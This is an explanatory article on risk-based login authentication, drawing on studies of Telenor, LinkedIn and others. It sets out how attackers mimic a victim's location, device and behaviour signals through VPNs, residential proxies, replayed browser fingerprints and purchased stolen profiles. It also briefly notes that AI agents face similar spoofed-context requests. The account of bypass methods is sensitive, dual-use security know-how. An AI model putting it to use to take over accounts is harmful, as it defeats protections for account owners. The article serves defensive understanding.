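# How attackers imitate the location, device and behaviour signals that systems trust, and what this means for AI agents

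## How systems decide whether to trust a request

Risk-based authentication is a method online services use to decide how much proof of identity to require when someone logs in. Besides checking the password, the service looks at where the connection comes from, which device sent the request and what time it arrived. These are contextual signals, which are facts about a request, other than a password or key, that help the service judge who sent it. If the signals resemble the account owner's earlier logins, the password is enough. If they differ, the service requires an extra check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, or refuses the login.

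Attackers respond with mimicry, which means imitating the contextual signals of a trusted person or system. A thief who has the right password, connects from the owner's city and uses the same kind of browser as the owner may never face the extra check. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions such as sending email, changing files or resetting accounts. Requests to an agent must also be checked to establish whether the sender is entitled to make them, often using only context such as a display name, a familiar writing style or a claim that permission exists. The login case is simpler to follow because researchers have written the reasoning as a formula and tested it on millions of real logins.

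### From request to decision

A correct password is weak evidence that the person logging in owns the account. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how attackers take usernames and passwords leaked from one website and automatically try them on others, hoping that people reused them. The obvious remedy is two-factor authentication, which also requires the user to prove possession of something else, such as a small hardware token, an app or, less securely, a phone number or email address. But most services make this optional, and few people turn it on. Wiefling and colleagues cite adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook in 2021. Risk-based authentication is meant for everyone else, and requires additional proof only when a login looks unusual.

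When a request arrives with a username and password, the service rejects it if the password is wrong. If the password is right, the service compares the request's contextual signals with a stored history of the account's earlier logins. It then computes a risk score, which estimates how likely the request is to come from someone other than the owner. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain et al., 2016), the first public evaluation of such a system, sets two thresholds on this score. The service grants access below the lower threshold and refuses it above the upper one. Between the two, the evidence is too weak to decide either way, so the service demands the extra check. After a successful login, the service adds it to the history used to assess later requests.

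Where the service sets its thresholds matters as much as the score. If it demands an extra check at very low scores, account owners face one at every login and might as well have two-factor authentication. If it demands one only at very high scores, nobody faces a check and the system protects nobody. Someone has to choose sensible thresholds between these extremes.

Markert, Schnitzler and colleagues (2022), in *As soon as it's a risk, I want to require MFA*, studied how 28 system administrators made that choice. ("MFA" is multi-factor authentication, of which two-factor authentication is the common form.) They gave the administrators a copy of the risk settings in Amazon Cognito, a login service that Amazon sells to other companies. Cognito sorts logins into low, medium and high risk, and the administrator assigns one of four responses to each level: allow the login, ask for an optional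 second factor, require a second factor, or block. With the optional second factor, users who have registered one must supply it, and everyone else gets in on the password alone. Amazon's default allowed low-risk logins and applied the optional second factor to both medium and high risk. Under that default, a thief who had the password to an account without a second factor would get in however high the risk score, although the owner would receive an email about it. The administrators either kept the defaults or used them as a guide, so this weakness is hardly rare.

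### Location, device and behaviour

Contextual signals concern location, device or behaviour. Location signals start from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and to which a server sends its replies. A service can use it to look up the country, usually the city, and the company that runs the network. Device signals describe the machine and its software. The most common is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser gives its name, its version and the operating system it runs on. Services can combine this with many other browser and device properties to form a browser fingerprint, which helps them recognise a returning device. Behaviour signals describe what the person does, such as the hour and weekday of the login or the rhythm of the typing. Some signals belong to more than one of these groups. Markert and colleagues note that Microsoft's system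 treats "impossible travel" as a warning, meaning two logins from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time available.

Systems can choose from many signals. In *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) recorded 247 features of the browser, network and device at each login by 780 users of an e-learning site for medical students, over more than a year and a half. More signals do not automatically mean more security, because they differ in where they come from.

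The requester's own device reports some signals, and the server has no independent way to confirm them. For example, a browser running on one operating system can send a user-agent string that names a different one. Anything a script measures inside the browser, including typing rhythm, is also a reported signal, because the script runs on a machine the requester controls. The server observes other signals itself. It reads the time of the login from its own clock, and it knows the IP address because it needs an address to send its replies to.

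An accurate observation can still mislead. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through an intermediate server, so the destination records that server's IP address instead of the user's. A system that infers location from this address may place the user on the wrong continent.

Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono proposed using round-trip time as a signal to address this gap. When the user enters the password, the server sends a small request for data to the device and times the reply. They took five measurements at each login and kept the shortest, since congestion or a poor mobile connection can lengthen a trip but nothing can make it shorter than the distance allows. If the IP address points to a nearby city and the replies keep arriving late, the device is probably somewhere else. Other researchers had proposed a similar measurement made by the browser, which the 2021 study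 rates as less trustworthy for the reason given above, that the requester's device would be reporting on itself. When Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues tested the server's version on a much larger service, they concluded that an attacker would need access to a device physically in the target area to fake a location, and that a VPN connection alone would no longer be enough.

### The scoring formula

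To turn signals into a risk score, Freeman and colleagues estimated how probable the login would be if an attacker had made it and how probable if the owner had, then took the ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test would catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms if a service knew both probabilities exactly. No service knows them exactly, so most of the work is estimating them from login records.

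In the form that Wiefling and colleagues printed in 2022, with the symbols shortened here, the score is

$$S_u = \left[\,\prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{p(v_k)}{p(v_k \mid u, L)}\,\right] \times \frac{p(u \mid A)}{p(u \mid L)}$$

The letter *u* stands for the user whose account the login is for, *d* for the number of signals, and *v_k* for the value of signal *k* in this login. *L* means that the login is legitimate and *A* that it is an attack. The symbol ∏ multiplies the fractions for all the signals together.

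- *p(v_k)* is the frequency of this value in the logins of all users. A popular browser has a high frequency and one household's network a tiny one.
- *p(v_k | u, L)* is the frequency of the same value in this user's own legitimate logins.
- *p(u | A)* is the probability that an attack, if there is one, is aimed at this user. Without data on attacks, Wiefling and colleagues treat all users as equally likely targets and set it to one divided by the number of users.
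- *p(u | L)* is this user's share of all logins to the service.

Suppose a household's network accounts for one in 100,000 logins across the service but half of one woman's logins. When she connects from it, the fraction is 0.00001 divided by 0.5, or 0.00002, and the score falls steeply. A network that accounts for one in 100 logins across the service but only one in 1,000 of hers gives a fraction of 10, and the score rises. A popular browser that she also uses gives a fraction near 1 and hardly changes the score. The last part of the formula adjusts for how often the account is used. A person who logs in ten times as often as the average user starts with a tenth of the average user's score, because any given login to their account is more likely to be routine.

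If a login shows a value that has never appeared in the owner's history, its frequency there is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for unseen values. In their example, a service has recorded nine logins from nine different addresses and assumes that three more addresses exist, so it gives every address, seen or unseen, a probability of one in twelve. They also group addresses by internet provider and country, so that a new address from the owner's usual provider looks less suspicious than one from a country where she has never been. The signals can also have different weights. In the 2022 study, the exact IP address had a weight of 0.6, the network operator 0.3 and the country 0.1.

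Freeman and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the signals are independent, which lets them multiply the fractions. They concede that this is untrue even of the two signals they tested, IP address and user-agent string, since mobile browsers are more common on phone companies' networks. In their data, the overlap was small enough that each signal still added information.

The other simplification, which matters more for mimicry, is that Freeman and colleagues assume the signals an attacker shows do not depend on whose account is under attack. They argue that someone working through a long list of stolen passwords cannot find out each victim's city and browser and adjust to them. Under that assumption, a service can use its general population of users to represent attackers instead of studying them victim by victim, so the top of each fraction is the value's frequency among all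 users. (The original formula also multiplied in a reputation for each value, such as how often a given address had been used for abuse. Wiefling and colleagues left that out of their basic version, and concluded from their tests that services should use attack data with caution or not at all.) In effect, the score compares the owner with a random user of the service. The top of the fraction therefore badly understates how often an attacker who has learned the owner's city and browser would show the right values.

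### Why mimicry works

A signal is evidence of a legitimate login only to the extent that account owners show it more often than attackers do. The simplest rule that Freeman and colleagues considered, using LinkedIn's records, was to flag any login from a country absent from the account's history. The country matched the history in 96.3% of legitimate logins but only 1.0% of attempts in one attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Checking the country therefore distinguished owners from that botnet very well. But among accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as taken over, the match rate was 93.3%, barely below that of the owners.

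LinkedIn was already checking the country when these takeovers happened, so most of the attacks that succeeded had passed that check, and the 93.3% figure does not describe attackers in general. Still, checking for a familiar country could give LinkedIn almost no help in finding the attacks its existing defences had let through, which were the ones it most needed to find.

A match on both city and device can be strong evidence that a login is the owner's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one correct-password login in 1,000 is an attack. Owners show their usual city in 95% of logins and their known device in 90%. Ordinary attackers show the right city 1% of the time and the right device 2%. If the two signals are independent within each group, owners match on both in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of logins, and attackers in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%. A double match is therefore 4,275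 times as likely in an owner's login as in an attack. Because owners' logins also outnumber attacks 999 to 1, only about one in 4.3 million logins that match on both is an attack.

Suppose a tenth of attackers match both the city and the device as often as owners do, while the rest match as rarely as before. Attackers as a group then match both in about 8.6% of attempts, a tenth of the owners' rate. About one matching login in 10,000 is now an attack, more than 400 times the earlier risk. If all attackers match as often as owners, the figure rises to one in 1,000, which is the same as it was before checking the city or the device, so the two signals no longer help to tell attackers from owners.

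Suppose a successful attack costs $10,000, an extra check costs $0.50 in messages, delay and annoyance, and the check always stops an attacker. The service should then demand a check whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.50 divided by 10,000, or one in 20,000.

| Attackers who match as often as owners | Chance that a login matching on both signals is an attack | Expected loss if the service grants access | Cheaper decision |
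|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4.3 million | $0.002 | Grant access |
| One in ten | 1 in 10,000 | $1.00 | Demand an extra check |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | $10.00 | Demand an extra check |

Once roughly one attacker in twenty can match the owner's signals, allowing even a login that matches on both signals is expected to do more harm than checking it. Before that point, the service would check only logins that fail to match on one or both signals, which include about one in seven of the owners' own logins. After it, everyone faces the extra check at every login. This amounts to two-factor authentication and removes the convenience that justified collecting the signals. A service that doesn't notice the change will keep granting access on evidence that no longer supports it.

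Real checks sometimes fail. Markert and colleagues cite a study in which extra checks stopped up to 94% of account hijackings that began with phishing (messages or pages that trick people into giving up their passwords). At that rate, a check in the middle row would still save about $0.94 and cost $0.50, so the decision would stay the same. A less valuable account or a more irritating check could reverse it.

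Keeping the formula secret would not help much either. Freeman and colleagues observe that an attacker who can copy the owner's signals almost exactly gains nothing more from knowing how the system combines them. That knowledge is useful when there are many signals, some harder to copy than others, and the attacker has to choose which to copy first.

### Signs that a mimic cannot afford

How hard a signal is to copy matters more than how well it has tracked owners in the past. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta gave this idea a general form in "Trust in Signs" (2001), an essay about trust between people. They start from the premise that nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, because honesty, good intentions and, strictly speaking, identity are hidden. People can observe only signs, such as a face, a signature, an accent or a manner of dress. Anyone who relies on a sign must judge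 whether it is genuine as well as whether the other person is trustworthy, because someone who lacks the quality may display the sign on purpose, as when a person with bad intentions smiles to seem kind.

Bacharach and Gambetta's test for trust comes from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s for the labour market. An employer can learn something about ability from a diploma only if able people find it easier to earn than others do. By Bacharach and Gambetta's test, a sign is secure against mimicry when displaying it is feasible for people who have the quality it indicates but too difficult or expensive for those who lack it.

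Whether a mimic can afford to fake a sign depends on what the mimic stands to gain. A sign that costs $100 to fake protects a $20 account well but a $10,000 account poorly. An opportunist who expects a large haul may be willing to spend more on looking trustworthy than an honest person would. Many signs are affordable for a few mimics to fake but not for most. These signs still carry some information, but the more dishonest people there are, the more sharply a sign has to separate them from honest people.

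Contextual signals can be ranked on this scale. Owners produce theirs without effort, by living where they live and using their own computers. For the mimic, the effort varies widely. A display name or a user-agent string is only text and takes almost no effort to copy. An IP address in the right country requires a VPN, and a short round-trip time requires a machine in the right area. Freeman and colleagues gave the difference in difficulty as one of their reasons for choosing the IP address and the user-agent string as their two signals. Requiring several signals at once makes imitation harder, though by less than the multiplication in the formula implies if the attacker can buy them all in a single purchase. Passkeys and other bound credentials are at the far end of the scale. They are cryptographic keys tied to one device, person or agent, and an outsider cannot reproduce them by studying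 the owner's habits.

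## Matching the victim's location: tests on real logins

Location is in the middle of that scale, so the value of checking it depends on how many attackers imitate it. Much of the public evidence comes from the 2022 study by Wiefling and colleagues. They had login records from Telenor, a Norwegian telecom company whose customers use one account for services such as cloud storage and billing.

The records run from February 2020 to February 2021 and contain 31.3 million login attempts on the accounts of 3.3 million people. Of these attempts, 12.5 million succeeded. Most people logged in only a few times (3.8 on average, with a median of two), so the system often had very little history to compare a new login with.

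### Four attackers who know the password

Wiefling and colleagues tested the system against four model attackers, who all have the victim's password but differ in how much of the victim's context they can copy.

- The naive attacker knows nothing else and connects from anywhere in the world.
- The VPN attacker knows the victim's country, connects from an address there and uses a popular browser.
- The targeted attacker knows the victim's location, device and browser, and shows values that the victim would be likely to show.
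- The very targeted attacker tries only once, with everything there is to learn about the victim, and may even have access to the victim's own device or home network.

For the first three, the researchers built attacks from real failed logins whose IP addresses were on a public list of addresses involved in cybercrime. For the fourth, they replayed 87 real takeovers, successful logins that Telenor's security team had identified as intrusions. They scored every login with Freeman and colleagues' formula, using the IP address and the user-agent string.

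The researchers chose what share of attackers to catch, such as 99%, and found the score threshold that would catch that share. They then replayed the owners' logins to count how often the service would have asked for an extra check. An attacker counts as caught if the score crosses the threshold, but crossing it stops the attack only if the attacker then fails the check. The table gives the results for a typical owner with 12 earlier logins.

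| Attacker | Share caught | How often the owner faces an extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | Every 6th login |
| VPN | 99% | Every 4th login |
| Targeted | 99% | Every 4th login |
| Targeted | 99.9% | Two logins in three |
| Very targeted | 78% (68 of 87) | Every 6th login |
| Very targeted | 94% (82 of 87) | Every login |

The two rows for the targeted attacker show how expensive the last few attacks are to catch. Out of 1,000 such attacks, the stricter threshold misses one instead of ten. To stop the other nine, the service has to interrupt owners at two logins in three instead of one in four. Suppose again that one login in 1,000 is an attack, that a check costs $0.50 and that a successful attack costs $10,000. Over a million logins, the stricter threshold adds about 416,000 checks, which cost $208,000, and prevents losses of $90,000. The service would do better to accept the nine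 losses, unless it suffers more attacks than this or its accounts are worth more. (The study's figures are medians, so the sum is a rough one.)

The targeted attacker gains surprisingly little over the VPN attacker, probably because of how the researchers simulated it. The targeted attacker is defined as knowing the victim's browser, but the researchers used the addresses and browsers that were most common among failed logins from listed addresses in Norway instead of copying each victim's own. The 99% therefore applies to an attacker who guesses well about Norwegian customers in general.

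The 87 takeovers are a better guide to an intruder who has studied one particular person, and the results are much less reassuring. A threshold that most owners would tolerate missed 19 of the 87. Even a threshold so strict that the typical owner would be checked at every login missed five. The sample is small and includes only the takeovers that Telenor noticed, so it may leave out the best imitations.

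Owners with a short login history were checked more often. To catch 99% of VPN or targeted attackers, the service had to check the typical owner with four earlier logins, about the average for this service, at every second login. It had to check people who logged in less than once a month almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues expect these people to put up with the checks because they come at most monthly, but warn that someone surprised by a check after several months may be unable to complete it.

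Owners' risk scores fall as their history grows. Lowering the threshold along with those scores eased the trade-off somewhat, catching the same share of attackers with fewer checks. Wiefling and colleagues also tried a simpler scoring rule that counts only exact matches with the account's history. A tiny change in its threshold cut the share of VPN attackers caught from 96% to 53%, while a change of that size made little difference with the formula.

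### Most attackers do not bother

Checking location is useful because most attacks come from outside the victim's country. At Telenor, this was true of 2.2 million, or 97%, of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified, and only 58,000 came from the same country. A service that caught only naive attackers would therefore still stop the great majority of attempts, with little disruption to users. At a setting that caught 90% of naive attackers, the typical account owner with 12 earlier logins never saw an extra check. The service would also need to keep less personal data, because three months of login history were enough against naive attackers, while catching most targeted attackers took six to twelve months.

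Google's results were similar. In an evaluation that Wiefling and colleagues cite, its system blocked 99.99% of automated takeover attempts and 92% of phishing attacks. A phishing page receives the victim's IP address and user-agent string along with the password, which may explain part of the gap.

These are good reasons to keep the check, even though attackers can mimic their victims. Trying millions of leaked passwords takes an attacker very little effort, and a check that blocks this forces the attacker to target victims one at a time.

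The 97% probably overstates how many attackers neglect location. The researchers identified attacks by checking IP addresses against a list of known bad ones, so they would have missed an attacker using an ordinary household's connection in Norway that wasn't on the list. The 58,000 attempts from the right country in a year are also a lot for one company.

Wiefling and colleagues found that raising the risk score of any address or browser that attackers had used before increased the number of checks for account owners under all four attacker models. Attackers tend to choose popular browsers, so the adjustment also raised the scores of the many honest people who use them. An attacker with an unusual browser could end up with a score in the normal range for owners.

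### Signals that held up

A service that cannot rely on a list of bad values needs signals that are hard to copy in the first place. In their 2021 study of the medical students' e-learning site, Wiefling and colleagues looked for signals that varied enough between people, took more than ten different values and increased the gap between the risk scores of attackers and owners. Only the IP address was good enough to use by itself. Seven others were strong additions to it, and the server observes every one of them:

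- the round-trip time, in three versions with different rounding
- the network operator
- the region
- the hour of the login
- the weekday and hour together.

Another 27 features qualified as additions under the same tests, but they came from the user's own browser or device, so the researchers ranked them as less reliable.

On the raw numbers, however, the browser looks like a much better signal than round-trip time. The researchers compared signals by dividing the average risk score of simulated attackers by the average score of owners, so a higher ratio meant a clearer separation. Adding the round-trip time, rounded to ten milliseconds, to the IP address raised this ratio by 1.75. Adding the user-agent string, together with the browser, operating system and device type derived from it, raised it by 10.33.

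But the simulated attackers took their values from other students on the site. The 10.33 therefore measures how well a browser distinguishes one student from another when nobody is pretending. An attacker can remove that advantage by copying the victim's user-agent string, which is one line of text. A cookie, a small file that the site had stored in the browser, performed best, but the researchers advise against relying on it because the risk models they tested could not cancel an old cookie, so a stolen one would count in a thief's favour indefinitely.

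Signals the server observes are harder to fake because the attacker has to do more for each victim than change what the browser sends. To show the right operator and region, the attacker needs access to that operator's network in that region. To match the victim's usual login hour, they have to know it and wait for it. An attacker with stolen passwords for victims in fifty cities can change the browser string for each one instantly, but needs a connection in each city to match their locations.

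Round-trip time is the hardest of these signals to imitate. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device 1,000 kilometres from the server cannot reply in less than ten milliseconds. A very fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the device is close, though a slow one proves little.

The Telenor records offered a rougher test of the same idea. Wiefling and colleagues had round-trip times for 5.1 million login attempts, all from mobile phones and each measured only once. Within a typical country, the times had a standard deviation of 290 milliseconds, far more than the roughly 20 milliseconds that the whole length of Norway would add, so a single reading from a phone is weak evidence of where a login came from. When the researchers took the median for each city, however, they found clear differences between some countries and even between some Norwegian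 counties.

Phones in Malaysia were one exception. They replied very quickly because Telenor ran mobile networks there and probably authenticated the phones locally. The measurement therefore gives the distance to the nearest equipment that takes part in the exchange, so a service has to know where that equipment is.

Wiefling and colleagues then tried replacing the exact IP address with the round-trip time, keeping only the operator and country. This separated targeted attackers from owners almost as well, with a ratio of 68.5 compared with 70.3 for the exact address. They consider this a privacy gain because a leaked round-trip time reveals less about a person than a leaked address. But it is less convenient for users. In the 2021 study, at a setting meant to catch 80% of targeted attackers, the rounded round-trip time triggered a check at two in three logins, compared with one in two for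 the IP address, so the researchers recommend giving the round-trip time less weight. Neither study tested the signal against people actively trying to defeat it.

### The weight that real services give to location

Companies rarely publish their rules for judging logins, so researchers have had to infer them from outside. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019), in *Is This Really You?*, tested Amazon, Facebook, GOG.com, Google, iCloud, LinkedIn, Steam and Twitch. They invented 28 people and opened 224 accounts for them. Between December 2017 and March 2018, software logged in to most of these accounts from fixed IP addresses in Cologne until each had a login history. The researchers then changed the IP address and observed how the services responded.

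GOG.com, a games shop, required an extra check for any new IP address, even one in the same building. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn allowed a login from Frankfurt but required an extra check for one from Paris. Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud required no extra check even for a login from Oregon.

In a second round, the researchers combined a new IP address with changes to the browser, language, login time and screen resolution. LinkedIn ignored any one or two of those changes when the address stayed the same, but any one of them triggered a check when the address moved to Frankfurt. Google emailed a warning about a new browser or screen resolution, but it demanded further proof only after several changes at once, such as a new address, browser and login time. Amazon and GOG.com seemed to consider only the address. Every service that reacted considered the IP address, and Wiefling and colleagues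 concluded that the services gave it the most weight.

In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) repeated the exercise with Google, Amazon and Facebook in late 2022. They travelled to some locations and used a VPN for others. Google reacted to impossibly fast travel between logins, but mainly on accounts that had required a phone number at sign-up. Accounts created through an Android phone's settings faced fewer checks, even if the researchers added a number later. Facebook refused every login from another continent and told the user that the password was wrong. When the login came from a neighbouring country, it blocked half of the accounts and let the rest in.

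Extra login checks don't always stop an attacker. When Amazon's system did respond, it asked the user to retype the password and solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. A human thief who has the password can do both. On a Google account with no recovery details, the check confirmed only that the user had a phone, so the researchers got in by giving an unrelated number and entering the code Google sent to it.

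Both tests were small. The 2019 study generally tried each new address with one invented person per service, and a company might have alerted its own staff without showing anything on the screen. Makowski and Pöhn used a handful of new accounts, some of which Facebook blocked during the study. All these companies may have changed their rules since. But the results broadly agreed that a new location inside the country usually passed, while a foreign one was much more likely to meet resistance. An attacker with an address in the victim's country avoids the change that the services treated as most suspicious.

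### Addresses in real homes

An ordinary VPN is an imperfect way to get such an address. Its customers usually share servers in data centres, and a login service can keep a list of those servers and treat logins from them as suspicious. Honest people use VPNs too, so the list will also flag some of them, but it gives the service some evidence of a possible attack.

A residential proxy routes its customers' traffic through a household's internet connection, so the destination sees an address that a normal internet provider assigned to a real home. The address appears on no list of VPNs, and if the login service blocks it for abuse, the people who live there lose access too. Google (2026) reports that operators of malicious proxy networks need code running on devices in millions of homes, and that they get it there through cheap gadgets, such as television boxes, that arrive with the software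 already installed, or through apps that conceal it. The owners normally don't know it is there.

A proxy of this kind supplies a neighbour's address, not the victim's own, so a login service could insist on the exact address, as GOG.com did. But internet providers reassign addresses and people travel with their phones, so account owners would face a check whenever their address changed. The more a service allows for such changes by accepting the same operator or the same town, the more useful a nearby proxy becomes to an attacker.

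Disruptions of proxy networks in 2026 give an idea of the size of the trade. In January, Google acted against IPIDEA. More than 550 threat groups that Google tracks had used the network in a single week, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. On July 2, Google and the FBI moved against NetNut, which Google estimates had at least 2 million devices. In one week of June, 316 distinct clusters of hacking activity, including criminal and espionage groups, had used addresses that Google suspected were NetNut's, for purposes that included password spraying (trying a few likely passwords on many accounts). Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reported that Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to control its devices and that the FBI seized hundreds of web domains.

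In the most recent case, on November 2, tech firms dismantled XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. According to Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, deliberately built and ran the network for profit. Several residential proxy brands sold access to the boxes' home IP addresses. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) lists account takeovers among the common uses of such proxies. It also reports that the operation probably cut the network off from over 10 million other infected devices.

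These figures show how many devices and groups were involved, but not how many login checks the proxies defeated. They also show that an attacker can rent a home IP address in a chosen country without breaking into a computer there. Shutting down one network doesn't end the supply. After the action against IPIDEA, Google saw that operators who lost devices bought capacity from their competitors and carried on as resellers. Google believes that many well-known proxy brands were selling NetNut's network under their own names.

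Round-trip time should still work against these proxies. The home device only passes traffic along, so the server's request still has to travel to the attacker's own machine and back, however close the proxy is to the victim. Wiefling and colleagues make this argument about a criminal service that sent its customers' logins through infected computers, but they did not test it on that service.

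## Copying the victim's browser: an experiment and a criminal market

A proxy in the right town gives a thief a plausible location, but the login still comes from an unfamiliar computer. Some services therefore compare the browser's fingerprint at each login with those from the account's earlier sessions, and skip the second factor if it matches. In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022) tested whether a thief could defeat this check by presenting the victim's fingerprint from another machine. They succeeded at ten of the sixteen services they examined. By then, criminals were already selling stolen fingerprints along with the victims' passwords.

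### Why a fingerprint is a weak secret

A web page builds a browser fingerprint by running a script that reads details such as the browser version, screen size, time zone and installed fonts. Some sites also have the browser draw a hidden image or process a short sound, because the result varies slightly with the device's hardware and software. The combination of these details can be rare enough to identify one device among many.

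A password protects an account because the owner reveals it only to the service, but a browser reveals its fingerprint to any site that runs the right script, without the owner seeing it happen. A phishing page can therefore collect the fingerprint while the victim is typing the password. The owner also can't easily replace a stolen fingerprint. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which at least 90% of the properties examined stayed the same for almost six months. Services need that stability to recognise a returning device, but the same stability keeps a stolen fingerprint useful for months.

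A cookie is a better secret, because the browser sends it only to the site that set it. A phishing page can't read the bank's cookie, although malware on the victim's computer can. (A key bound to the device is better still.)

A site can make its fingerprint differ from other sites' by choosing its own image for the browser to draw. This adds little protection, because the browser will draw the same image for any site that requests it, including an attacker's. Many sites did not choose their own image. Three of the tax-preparation services that Lin and colleagues tested used the standard settings of the same free software, so a fingerprint taken with those settings would have worked at all three.

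### The experiment

Lin and colleagues found the login pages of 11,527 of the 20,000 most popular websites, and most of these pages collected at least a basic fingerprint. But when the researchers manually tested 300 popular sites that offered two-factor authentication, they found that only 16 used fingerprints to recognise a device at login. The others relied on cookies, and the researchers suspect that most of the fingerprinting was for tracking visitors.

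Many of the 16 were services where a stolen account is worth a lot. Six of the 12 banks and tax-preparation services in the sample used fingerprints this way, compared with about 3% of the other sites. The researchers withheld the companies' names.

The researchers used two laptops, a Mac running Chrome as the victim's device and a Windows machine running Edge as the attacker's. They used only their own accounts or ones they had opened for the test. They first logged in from the Mac until the service treated it as familiar. Then they entered the correct password on the Windows laptop to confirm that an unfamiliar device would face an extra check. To find out how the service recognised the Mac, they deleted its cookies and other stored data and logged in again. If the service still recognised the Mac, it was probably using the fingerprint.

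Finally, they logged in from the Windows laptop while it presented the Mac's fingerprint. They counted the attack as successful if the service did not ask for the second factor. They never completed an extra check on the Windows laptop, so no service had a legitimate reason to trust it. Over six months in 2021, they retested the affected services at least 20 times.

The outcome depended on how each service treated the IP address.

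| What the service required of the IP address | Services | Did the copied fingerprint work? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A bank, a trading service, two tax services, an online shop | Yes, at all five |
| A familiar address, but the service believed what the request said about its own origin | A credit card company, a trading service, a ride-sharing company | Yes, at all three |
| An address in the owner's usual city | A food and drink company, an ad-blocking service | Yes, at both |
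| An address the owner had used before | A bank, two tax services, an online shop, a food and drink company, a web infrastructure company | No, at none of the six |

At nine of the ten vulnerable services, the copied fingerprint bypassed the second factor. The tenth, the ad-blocking service, did not use two-factor authentication by default and only emailed customers about logins from new devices. The copied fingerprint prevented that email.

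More elaborate fingerprints made no visible difference. Six of the 16 services included drawn images in their fingerprints, and some of these also checked fonts or sound. Four of the six accepted the copied fingerprint, and the two that rejected it also required a known IP address. All the protection in this experiment came from that requirement, which relies on a signal the server observes directly. A residential proxy in the same town does not meet it, but account owners face an extra check whenever their address changes, as they do under GOG.com's rule.

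The researchers looked for services that might be vulnerable, and the ten that failed are only about 3% of the 300 they tested, so the failure rate of ten out of sixteen does not apply to the web as a whole. The attack works only if the victim opens the phishing page in the browser they normally use for the account. If they open it on their phone but have only used their laptop for banking, the thief copies the wrong fingerprint. A thief with only a list of leaked passwords has no fingerprints to copy, so the check still works against that attack. But phishing does give the thief a fingerprint, and Lin and colleagues cite studies in which it was the most common way of hijacking accounts.

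### What phishing sites were collecting

To find out whether criminals could already do this, Lin and colleagues examined three collections of phishing sites, totalling more than 300,000 sites and dating from May 2018 to April 2021. They could observe the scripts of about half the sites. Among these, the share that collected some fingerprint data rose from 74% in the oldest collection to 91% in the newest.

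That figure includes sites that read only basic details such as the browser's name, which phishing sites also use to hide from security scanners. A better measure is how many sites imitating a particular service collected everything needed to get past its check. For one of the vulnerable banks, 1 of 83 sites did so in the first collection, 14 of 685 in the second and 74 of 330 (22%) in the third. For the ride-sharing company, six sites collected the right kinds of data but had the browser draw the wrong images, so their copies of the victim's browser would have failed the check.

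The number of phishing sites aimed at that bank rose every year from 2016 to 2020. Another bank, which required a known IP address, was a much more popular target in 2018 and 2019, but attacks on it fell sharply in 2020. Phishers may have been moving to the easier target, but Lin and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not know what checks either bank had used in earlier years.

### How the companies responded

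The researchers reported the problem to every vulnerable company, and six had replied by the time they published. The vulnerable bank confirmed the attack and began working on a fix. An online shop replied that it already knew about the problem.

Some services changed their behaviour during the study, though the researchers could not tell whether their report was the reason. A trading service turned on two-factor authentication for new customers but not for existing ones. A tax service switched from fingerprints to cookies. The web infrastructure company weakened its defences before the researchers reported anything. It had checked the device and IP address even during open sessions, which stopped the researchers from using a copied cookie on another machine. After it dropped both checks, the copied cookie worked from anywhere.

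Lin and colleagues recommend using fingerprints only together with cookies and strict address checks. They also want services to offer a second factor at every login and turn it on by default for valuable accounts. Eight of the vulnerable services offered this, but customers had to find the option and turn it on themselves.

### A market for complete profiles

Requiring a cookie as well as a fingerprint stops a phishing page but not malware, which can take both from the victim's computer. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) examines an invitation-only Russian market that sold data collected by such malware. Each profile came from one infected computer and could include passwords, cookies and browser details. The market's operators said they updated profiles when victims changed their passwords or software. They also supplied software that made a buyer's browser look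 like the victim's, so buyers needed little skill.

Campobasso and Allodi, who gave the market a pseudonym for their own safety, counted about 262,000 profiles on sale in early 2020. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and half the profiles cost $5 or less. By Bacharach and Gambetta's test, a familiar device is a poor sign of an honest customer if the account is worth thousands of dollars and the means of imitating the device cost only a few dollars.

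Only 4.3% of the profiles contained a fingerprint taken directly from the victim's browser. For others, the market could assemble one from the rest of the stolen data. The price of a profile depended mostly on what a buyer could steal with it. Campobasso and Allodi estimated how much each feature added to the price, holding the others constant. Access to a cryptocurrency account added $10 to $14 and access to a payment or banking account added $6 to $9, while a real fingerprint added between $0.55 and $1.31, depending on which other features they included in the calculation.

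For ethical reasons, Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, so they could not test how well the profiles worked. Customers boasted in a chat channel about emptying bank accounts, but nobody could verify their claims.

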